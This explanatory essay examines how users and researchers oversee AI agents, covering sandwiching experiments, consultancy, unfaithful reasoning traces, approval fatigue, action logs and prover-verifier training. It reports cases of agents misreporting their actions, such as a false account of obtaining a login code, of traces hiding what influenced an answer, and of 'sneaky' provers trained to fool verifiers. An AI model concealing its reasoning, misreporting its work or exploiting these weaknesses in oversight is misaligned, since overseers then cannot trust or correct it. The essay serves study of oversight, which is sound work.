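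To test a method of oversight, researchers need to know when the judge was right, which they can't know if nobody can check the system's answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this difficulty is part of the definition of scalable oversight, which is needed for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the result at the end.

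Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with a great deal of nonsense. A group of people with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. Once the group believed it had succeeded, doctors would assess the advice. If it was bad, the researchers would change the method and start again. The eventual goal is a method that works on the first attempt without expert correction, because no expert will be able to correct some future systems.

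Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version in 2022. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants could not read in the five minutes they had for each question.

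| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Long stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert humans, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants thought they had learned to question it well. They asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to check whether the model's answers were consistent.

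The experiment was small. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing too well unaided, which left results from four people on each task. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes use, partly because participants were sometimes very confident and wrong. On the exam questions where the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, its answer was right 81% of the time.

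### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts of those conversations. On the exam questions, longer conversations ended in worse answers, although they might be expected to end in better ones if careful questioning had produced the gains. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. On the story questions, conversation length made no significant difference.

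Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Each question had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as participants did on their own. If she accepted the model's answer wherever she would have guessed, and it was right on 57% of those questions (its score when asked directly), she would score about 76%. Participants scored 75.4% with the model. The same rough calculation gives 72% for the stories, but participants scored 76.8%, so the model probably helped them there in other ways too, such as by finding quotations they could check.

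The match on the exam questions may be partly luck. The transcripts also have another possible explanation, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard and would get more of those wrong however well they asked. Even so, the experiment can't show that participants were good at judging the model's arguments, because a team could have scored just as well without judging any.

The rule also stops helping as models improve. Once a model knows everything its judge knows, a judge who answers what she can and defers to the model on the rest gets exactly the same score as the model alone. Ruth can still use the rule where she knows something the agent may not, such as that a payment was a birthday present, but she has nothing to add on how the agent weighed 200 decisions.

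### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could catch a model's errors if they had time, pay and access to the internet. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four hard questions with a model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Those who could use only the conversation scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted the model's answers.

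In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and experts had verified which was correct. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and estimated again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

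Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one example from the extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025), participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." According to GPT-4's answer, one used the verb for crying and the other the verb for screaming, and its guidance was to look up both verbs. Most people could do that, but the suggestions for law and surgery questions were often harder to act on.

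Participants with the guidance answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.19). In the first of two waves of participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. In the second, where everyone could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, there was no significant difference. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers without any research would have given a score of 75%, so the participants' research, which averaged about 16 hours per person, did not improve accuracy.

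Their research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong and the research should have exposed the error. Over the whole procedure, they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they had some ability to tell the difference.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search turns up no problem. Suppose a participant starts 75% confident that an answer is right, and her research would turn up an objection to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Her confidence should rise to about 79% if she finds no objection and drop to 50% if she finds one. Averaged over the wrong answers, it should fall to about 71%. The participants' average rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing. However, there were only 12 wrong answers, and the online material about some of them may have been misleading.

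The participants' comments support this reading. One, who had found nothing that disputed the model, wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The guidance may have made this worse by directing people to the wrong things to check. For the wrong answers, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, and only 55% of the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority were likely to do so.

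A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73% on average, though individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. If their errors had been independent of GPT-4's, they would have agreed with GPT-4 on about 61% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers would have been right. Where they disagreed, GPT-4 would have been right only slightly more than half the time. Comparing the two sets of answers would not have raised overall accuracy, but it would have shown which answers to doubt. Participants who had read GPT-4's argument first could no longer do research independently of it.

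The model dates from 2023, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. Better methods may get better results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after hearing two sides argue. Experts might also have caught more errors than lay people did. Still, the main experiment is close to what a conscientious user would do, which is to read the agent's explanation, spend a while checking it and then decide.

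### Open consultancy

Participants in that experiment heard from one AI system, which argued for the answer it preferred, a setup called open consultancy. In ordinary consultancy, the experimenter assigns the system an answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A judge who always agrees with the system then scores only 50%, so a method that makes judges more discerning has plenty of room to show an improvement. In open consultancy, a judge who always agrees scores as well as the system does. That score is hard to beat when the system is good, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had beaten it using another oversight method on a frontier model.

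The term comes from Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), where it also requires the developer to train the system to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues use it more loosely, without the extra training, and that sense is sufficient for personal agents. Training on people's approval can make a model somewhat more persuasive, even though developers don't usually aim to maximise persuasiveness.

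Open consultancy is the normal situation for anyone who uses a personal agent. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that once a model is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Ruth's agent chose the conclusion, the 14 decisions that support it and the wording of the explanation. No second system argued that her estimates are normally sound or pointed to her friends' plans that had come in under budget. If she asks follow-up questions, the same agent will answer them.

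Akbir Khan, who has worked on experiments with AI debate, objects that a non-expert in this position can hardly tell truth from falsehood. He says that he could argue plausibly either that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and that a judge who heard only one of these arguments would accept it. According to Zhang and colleagues, many errors in experiments with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Ruth's agent could also obscure evidence without intending to deceive her. Fourteen overruns look damning on their own, but less so if another 60 of her friends' plans cost what she had expected.

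Recchia and colleagues describe an "implicit consultancy effect", in which a judge who can guess what a capable system would say may lean towards that answer without hearing it. They propose the effect for further study and have not measured it. The effect would be hard to avoid with an agent that a user consults every day, since after a year she can probably predict much of what it will say about her.

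### What does not carry over to a private user

A user who wants to apply this research to her own agent is in a different position from a laboratory judge in several ways.

The most basic difference is that nobody has an answer key for Ruth's reasoning. An expert wrote the Lojban questions and knew the answers. An accountant could tell Ruth what all 200 of her plans cost, but whether she "underestimates" depends on which overruns count and which of her notes she meant as forecasts. Sandwiching requires someone who can say at the end whether the judge was right, and there may be no such person for this claim.

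Ruth also could not tell from her own experience whether a method had improved her judgement by eight percentage points, though such an improvement would be well worth having. Recchia and colleagues calculated that to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about that size, they needed 106 people answering 48 questions each, more than 5,000 judgements in all. Ruth has one purchase to decide on. If she goes ahead, she may not know the full cost for years, and if she declines, she will never know what it would have been.

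Ruth's verdict does not train the model directly either. When a developer collects thousands of ratings, some of the raters' mistakes cancel out, and experts can recheck a sample. Ruth can correct an entry in her agent's memory, if the product allows it, or send feedback that is pooled with everyone else's. Neither is likely to make the agent noticeably better at assessing how she estimates costs. Her task is easier in one respect, because she doesn't have to produce a rating for a model to train on. She can leave the question open and buy a smaller share of the business.

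Finally, Ruth's competence as a judge is itself in dispute. In a sandwiching experiment, everyone knows that the non-experts lack knowledge, and researchers can measure how well they do unaided, as Bowman and colleagues did before excluding the two who did too well. Ruth has no such score, and the agent's claim is higher-order evidence against the ability she would use to assess it. *Foundational Challenges* raises a related problem for developers of how an overseer should respond when a system trained with scalable oversight seems to be misbehaving, since the system may have gone wrong or may have detected something the overseer missed.

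This also makes it harder to predict how Ruth would err. Recchia's participants had no stake in contract law or Lojban, and they tended to look for signs that the model was right, which made them too trusting. Ruth has decided to invest, and the seller is a friend. She may look for signs that the agent is wrong and become more sure of her own estimate when she finds nothing conclusive against it, so the same habit of seeking confirmation could make her too dismissive of the agent.

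### Tests that a developer could run first

One reply is that Ruth should not have to do any of this herself, because a developer could test the agent before releasing it. The developer could recruit volunteers willing to share several years of records and have accountants decide, under an agreed definition, which of the volunteers' cost estimates had been too low. The agent would then make claims about how each volunteer estimates costs, and the volunteers would accept or reject those claims after whatever checks a normal user might make.

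Such a test would supply much of what Ruth lacks: an answer key, at least for estimates whose purpose the volunteers recorded at the time, and enough cases to measure how often the agent's criticism is right. It would also show how often people accept the agent's false claims and reject its true ones. Following Recchia and colleagues, the developer should compare the volunteers with someone who accepts everything the agent says, since a checking procedure that does no better wastes the user's time. The developer could then use the results to train the next version.

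There is little sign so far that users can count on this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Companies may run unpublished tests, but users can't rely on results they haven't seen. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures and safeguards in AI agents, considers it too early to rank the main oversight methods for agents in production. Some of the best results come from mathematics, where each step has an answer that someone can check, which is often not true of the open-ended work that agents do.

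Even a good test would give Ruth only an average. Suppose the agent's criticisms of this kind were right 80% of the time in the test. The volunteers might have kept more careful notes than Ruth does, or labelled their forecasts as forecasts. If her notes are full of ceilings and hopeful guesses, the agent could be wrong about her far more than 20% of the time.

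## What a user can establish by checking part of an answer

Ruth has no developer's test to go by, so she has to judge the conclusion from what her agent can show her. She can open the records it cites, read its argument and its reasoning trace (the text the model wrote while working on the problem), and check a log of its actions. Any of these might expose a mistake. If she finds none, what she has established depends on which of them she checked.

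### The records an agent cites

After opening the 14 records, Ruth knows that they are accurate, but she doesn't know how often her other plans cost more than she had estimated. Suppose friends proposed 40 of the 200 plans, and these 14 (35%) cost more than she had estimated, as did 56 of the other 160 (also 35%). Ruth would then be no more likely to underestimate the cost of a friend's plan than any other, and the pattern the agent reported would not exist.

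Reading the 14 records more carefully would not reveal this, because they would look exactly the same if the pattern were real.

| Friends' plans that ran over | Other plans that ran over | What this means for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 40 (35%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | She underestimates friends' plans far more often than others |
| 14 of 40 (35%) | 56 of 160 (35%) | Who proposed the plan makes no difference |
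| 14 of 40 (35%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | She underestimates friends' plans less often than others |

Ruth's agent was helping her buy into a friend's business, so it had an obvious reason to search her mail for other plans friends had proposed. If it stopped after finding 14 overruns, it never examined the other 160 decisions.

Ruth could find out without reading all 160 by checking a random sample of 30, which would take her ten hours at twenty minutes each. If 35% of the other plans ran over, she should expect 10 or 11 overruns in the sample, and if only 10% did, about three. She would learn much more about the agent's claim this way than by looking at the 14 again. She should draw the sample herself, since a list chosen by the agent could be one-sided too. A second agent could also supply the missing comparison.

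A user with less patience might open only a few of the cited records. If one of the 14 is false and she opens five at random, her chance of finding it is 5 in 14, or 36%. To have a 90% chance, she would need to open 13. Spot checks work better against an agent that is careless throughout. If three of the 14 are false and she opens five, she has a 77% chance of finding at least one.

A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether an agent regularly makes things up, but a poor way to find a single bad citation. How much one bad citation matters depends on the conclusion. The warning to Ruth would hardly change if it rested on 13 examples. If her agent told her that she could leave her flat in March without a penalty, the answer might depend on one clause of the lease, so she should read that clause.

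### The argument it gives

Ruth can check the agent's argument before she opens any records. The argument supports a warning about friends in particular only if their plans run over more often than her other plans do, or by larger amounts. The agent hasn't claimed either. Ruth could notice this gap in a few minutes, and she would then know to look at the 160 decisions the agent left out.

The agent might reply that it never compared friends with anyone else, and meant only that her estimates for their plans are too low. The counts do not support that either. If her estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, about half of her friends' plans would run over, and only 35% did. However, the amounts could still prove the agent right. If the 14 plans ran over by £3,000 each and the other 26 came in £50 under, friends' plans have cost her £40,700 more than she expected in total. Whether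 she underestimates depends on whether she counts the overruns or adds up the differences, and the agent did not specify which.

If an argument passes this kind of check, its conclusion follows from the stated premises, but the premises may still be false. The agent may also have reached its conclusion in some other way, since a model can write a good argument for an answer it already has. If Ruth points out the missing comparison, her agent may well reply that only 10% of her other plans ran over. That would repair the argument but give her another claim to check, though one with a definite answer.

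Arguments also depend on assumptions that the agent didn't mention prominently, or at all. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets.

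Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because she happened to be watching at the right moment.

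Ruth's agent may have done every sum correctly but treated her spending limits as forecasts of what she would spend. She will find that mistake only if she knows what the agent assumed.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only to the extent that they help people verify it. Most explanations don't, because they list the factors the system considered, and the reader would still have to do most of the task herself to check the answer.

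An explanation can help when it is easier to check than the problem is to solve. Finding the way out of a large maze can take several minutes, but someone shown a marked route can see in seconds whether it runs through a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five experiments with 731 participants. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. As they expected, explanations reduced over-reliance (accepting the system's answer when it was wrong) when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

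On this account, Ruth's agent explained the part of its work that was easy to check. It linked to a note and a set of payments, so she could confirm an overrun without searching her mail. A paragraph about how the agent weighed the 200 decisions would not save her any work, because she would have to weigh them all herself to test it.

A more useful explanation would be a table of all 200 decisions, with columns for who proposed the plan, her estimate and the actual cost. Ruth could sort it and count 14 overruns out of 40 and 56 out of 160 within a few minutes. She would still need to check the table's accuracy, but she could do that with a random sample. If 10% of the rows contained errors, checking 20 would find at least one of them about 89% of the time.

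The other two studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether better explanations help people check an agent's work. In the second study, participants judged whether the agent had answered correctly on tasks it had already finished. They saw the full record of the agent's steps and one of three types of summary. A flowchart showed what the agent had done and in what order. A "citation" summary justified the answer in a few sentences linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

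| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart gave participants the most information about the agent's process but helped them least in finding its errors. When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". An agent can make a mistake at any step of a sensible plan, and a diagram of the plan does not show where. But each type of summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so some of the differences between summaries may be due to the tasks.

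For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with links to the relevant steps, screenshots and websites. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one.

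Their judgements hardly improved. They were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. In the experiments by Recchia's team, confidence also rose after people did their own research.

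The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick next to it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The interface made it quicker to check what the agent had written down, but a user also needs to know what the agent overlooked. One participant said he could check whether certain facts were right, but not whether the search had been complete.

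These are small studies, and the time saved could be due to chance. Many participants in the third study redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. The results suggest that an interface can save people time and make them feel surer without helping them catch more mistakes, but they don't refute the theory about the effort of checking.

### What a reasoning trace can reveal

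A reasoning trace looks like better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation does, because the model writes the trace before answering and not mainly to persuade the user. On a long task, the model may also need the trace to keep track of its work, so the trace probably includes some of what shaped the answer, but it may leave out something important.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace shows what influenced its answer by giving the model a reason to change that answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so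 39% of the time. In the other cases, the trace gave the reader no sign that the hint had affected the answer.

Both models date from early 2025, and the traces of newer models are not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, had become less monitorable, meaning that someone reading them is less able to detect what the model is doing and why.

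This means that when a trace doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose Ruth's sister once complained in an email that Ruth can never say no to a friend, and Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that this email influenced the agent's conclusion. If the agent's traces mention such influences in 25% of the cases where they occur, and Ruth finds no mention of the email, the chance that it influenced the conclusion drops only to 43%.

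Ruth would learn much more from finding the email in the trace. If the agent noted her sister's complaint and then began looking for examples, Ruth would know that it had started from the conclusion and collected evidence for it. So a trace is worth reading for signs of a mistake, but finding none should not reassure a user much.

Even professionals rarely read traces closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them daily. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unless something prompted them to, and those who did usually skimmed it. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did. One developer said that an agent gives the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time, and sounds just as confident when it does.

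The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. The developers had good reasons for some of these habits. They often gave agents small pieces of work and tested the results afterwards, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think may explain why they felt little need to watch. They also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One read every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

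Ruth can't test her agent's conclusion by running it, as a developer can with code. She may share another of the developers' problems. When they asked an agent to fix one thing, it could change others, so they felt they had to review everything again. If Ruth tells her agent that a former colleague is not a friend, it may reconsider the whole list and return a different set of decisions. She would then know little about the new decisions from the five hours she spent on the original 14.

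### What a log of actions can settle

A user can check a log kept by the surrounding software to see which files the agent opened, what it sent and when. If Ruth's log shows that the agent opened only the 40 decisions involving friends, the agent can't have compared them with the other 160 during that task, and she can disregard any suggestion that friends' plans are worse. If the agent opened all 200, she can't tell from the log whether it compared them.

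Users may not be able to tell a log of this kind from the model's own account of what it did. In a pizza-ordering task from the first Magentic-UI study, the text describing the agent's actions listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two, so looking at the cart itself would have revealed the error.

An agent's explanation of its own actions also needs checking. Business Insider reported in September 2026 that an Instinct agent had given its user a false account of how it obtained a login code. Services normally send such codes by text message or email, and the message shows who sent it and when. A user can check the agent's account against that message unless the agent has deleted it. She has fewer ways to check what the agent did in its browser, which she cannot watch live.

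A user may also see what an agent did but struggle to explain it, as with the "$1" messages that James Frakes's agent sent to buyers. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes how Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave a Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts. The agent posted his balances, building project costs and car insurance payments to his company's Slack, where his employees could read them. Mac had set up a separate agent for work and thought he had kept the two apart. When he asked what had happened, the agent told him, "That's on me." According to Mint, it had confused chat groups with similar names.

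A log would have shown Mac which group received the message and when, but not that the agent had mistaken one group for another, because a mistaken message and an intended one leave the same entry. Mint notes that agents break a request into steps that they often don't spell out to the user, and this kind of confusion can occur at any step.

Developers of agents say much more about recording actions than about dealing with bad ones. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) judged how clearly each of 63 public documents about agents described several features that help hold an agent to account. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

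| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the agent's actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Stopping point before an important action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Way for a person to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Some rows add up to 62 because a feature did not apply to one of the documents.)

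A check counted as independent only if it was separate from the part of the system that acted, or used meaningfully different evidence. Asking the same model again did not automatically qualify. Many documents mentioned reviewers, judges or tests without explaining what evidence these checks used or whether they could stop the agent. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI systems that people can contest, not about an agent in use.

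Shi and DiFranzo argue that a detailed record can end up replacing accountability. The user can see what happened, but she has to find the error and prove it, often too late to prevent the consequences. Their counts only partly support this. One person did the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents detailed enough to analyse, so the counts don't measure how common these features are in agents generally. Companies may also have controls they don't describe publicly, and researchers writing about how well an agent completes tasks have little reason to discuss how a customer could complain.

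The missing features would also have to work differently for a conclusion than for an action. Ruth could ask for the money back if her agent paid the wrong bill. But if its warning persuades her to turn down the business, the decision will look like her own, and the log will contain no mistaken payment for her to find.

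## Limiting the assistant

Ruth could respond to these gaps by restricting what her agent reads, what it does without her approval, what it tells her about herself unasked, and the form of its answers. Each of these limits protects her from something, but it can also prevent her from getting a warning she needs.

### What the agent may read

An agent cannot leak or draw conclusions from a record it has never seen, so limiting what it can read protects the user from more kinds of harm than the other limits do. The agent can still be useful. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes using Muse with only two accounts connected from outside Meta, OpenTable and Spotify, and considers both low-stakes. Muse could still track prices, turn saved Instagram videos into a recipe book and build a dashboard of the writer's published work.

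Most accounts hold far more information than any one task requires. If Ruth opens her mailbox so that the agent can find her friend's business plan, it can also read any passport scan or medical letter she has emailed. She may also be wrong about what she has shared. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse could read all his text messages after he installed its Mac app, although he believed he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten thought the design was at fault even if he had clicked something without realising it.

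The drawback is that the agent has less information. Ruth's agent needed her mail to identify who proposed each plan, her notes for the estimates and her bank accounts for the payments. If she had withheld any of these, she would not have received the warning, which may or may not be true.

Withholding only some of the evidence can be worse, because the agent may reach a conclusion anyway. Suppose 35% of Ruth's other plans ran over, the same share as for friends' plans, but most of those other plans are in a work account she keeps private. The agent could still find the 14 overruns, but it would miss the evidence that friends make no difference. If Ruth limits what it reads, she should treat anything it tells her about her habits as a claim about only the records she shared.

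### What it may do without asking

Requiring the assistant to ask first protects the user from actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to a friend, but every request takes some of her attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop looking closely at what they are approving.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. About 62% of users have either used a mode that skips the requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips them.

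Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

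Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with that automated check. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer with her own code, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. People may take more care over their own money. But if a personal agent made 1,000 requests in a year, five of them harmful, a user who caught 13.6% of the harmful ones would stop fewer than one on average.

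*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that approving each step demands more than people can sustain. To judge a request properly, the user has to assess it as an expert would, anticipate side effects and remember where it fits in a plan with many steps, all while trying to get something else done.

Granting permanent permission saves the user from approving each action, but she may approve more than she intends. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to help him sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, and later complained that it had given out his home address without permission. Engadget reports that Robb then worked out what had happened. Muse had drafted a message that included the address for collection, and he had expected Muse to check with him before sending it to anyone. But he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time",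 so Muse sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer".

Fewer, larger approval requests may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans may simply give people more to disagree with, but users at least seem to read them. Ruth could let her agent file receipts and compare prices without asking, but require her approval for any payment over £100 and any message about the purchase.

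Anthropic instead made the automated check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. This moves the decision from the user to another AI system, which is a form of verification by proxy.

### What it may say about the user unasked

Approval settings do not cover what an agent tells its user. Ruth could instruct her agent not to comment on her judgement unless she asks. This would spare her its false alarms and reduce the risk that she defers to it merely because it seems to know her.

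The candid agent described earlier flags 48 of Ruth's 200 decisions, and 32 of those are mistakes. If it may speak only when asked, it will warn her only about decisions she already doubts. If she asks about a quarter of her decisions, and is no more likely to doubt her mistakes than her other decisions, she would be warned of 8 of the 32 mistakes.

The rule also makes the agent's silence uninformative. When the candid agent is free to object and does not, the chance of an error falls from 20% to 5%, but if Ruth has told it not to object, the chance stays at 20%.

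A narrower rule would let the agent volunteer facts but not diagnoses. It could tell Ruth that 14 of the 40 plans her friends proposed cost more than she had estimated, give her the matching figure for her other plans, and leave her to decide what the numbers mean. She could check both counts with a random sample, though the agent could still influence her by choosing which facts to mention and when.

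None of these rules stops the agent from forming an opinion of Ruth. It might record that she is a poor judge of costs and then show her only the cheaper businesses for sale, without telling her. If she bans unprompted criticism, she should at least be able to ask what the agent has concluded about her.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Ruth could also insist on answers in a form she can check. Researchers call this legibility, and developers can train a model for it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when OpenAI researchers trained a model to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems without rewarding clarity. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less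 accurate.

Their alternative, prover-verifier training, trains two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, then writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In the next round, a new verifier learns from examples that include the earlier sneaky solutions, and the prover has to adapt.

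In one main series of runs, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws.

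The method aims for completeness, meaning that the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions, and soundness, meaning that it rejects incorrect ones, even those written to fool it. Ruth's 14 records lack soundness because they would look the same if the pattern did not exist, and a clearer layout would not fix that.

Kirchner's prover gave answers that were easier to check, but it was less accurate than the model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the other model, so the user would get 20 fewer right answers for every 100 problems. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax" and suggested avoiding it by letting one model solve the problem and training a second to make the solution readable.

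Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. Their solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the readable versions written by their "translator" model had the right answer 56.9% of the time. A model trained in roughly Kirchner's way scored 22.3%. So the loss of accuracy may come from asking one model both to solve the problem and to make the solution readable, though Kim and Lee say their comparison model may also have suffered because it could not reason before writing its proof. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

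More capable models do not necessarily write more legibly without such training. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer opening sections of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models, and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The leading open models did relatively poorly on this test. How useful a trace is to another model may differ from how useful it is to a person.

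Prover-verifier training would be hard to apply to the agent's claim about Ruth because it needs problems with known answers, and nobody has those for her reasoning. Also, a valid mathematical proof establishes its conclusion regardless of how the model found it. Ruth's agent could write a readable justification that left out how it chose the 14 decisions, which is part of what she needs to check.

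### Asserting only what the user can follow

A stricter rule would forbid the agent from making any claim if the user cannot follow the reasons for it. The agent could then never persuade Ruth by seeming authoritative, and she would have a chance to catch a bad argument before acting on it. This could be an improvement for someone whose agent is flattering or careless.

But the rule would also suppress true warnings. Suppose Ruth could follow the grounds for a quarter of the candid agent's 48 warnings, and that true and false warnings were equally easy to follow. She would hear 12 warnings, 8 of them true, and miss the other 24 true ones. Since the warnings she missed would have been right as often as the ones she heard, the rule would help her only if she used the grounds to reject some of the four false warnings she heard, or if false conclusions were harder to put in a form she could follow.

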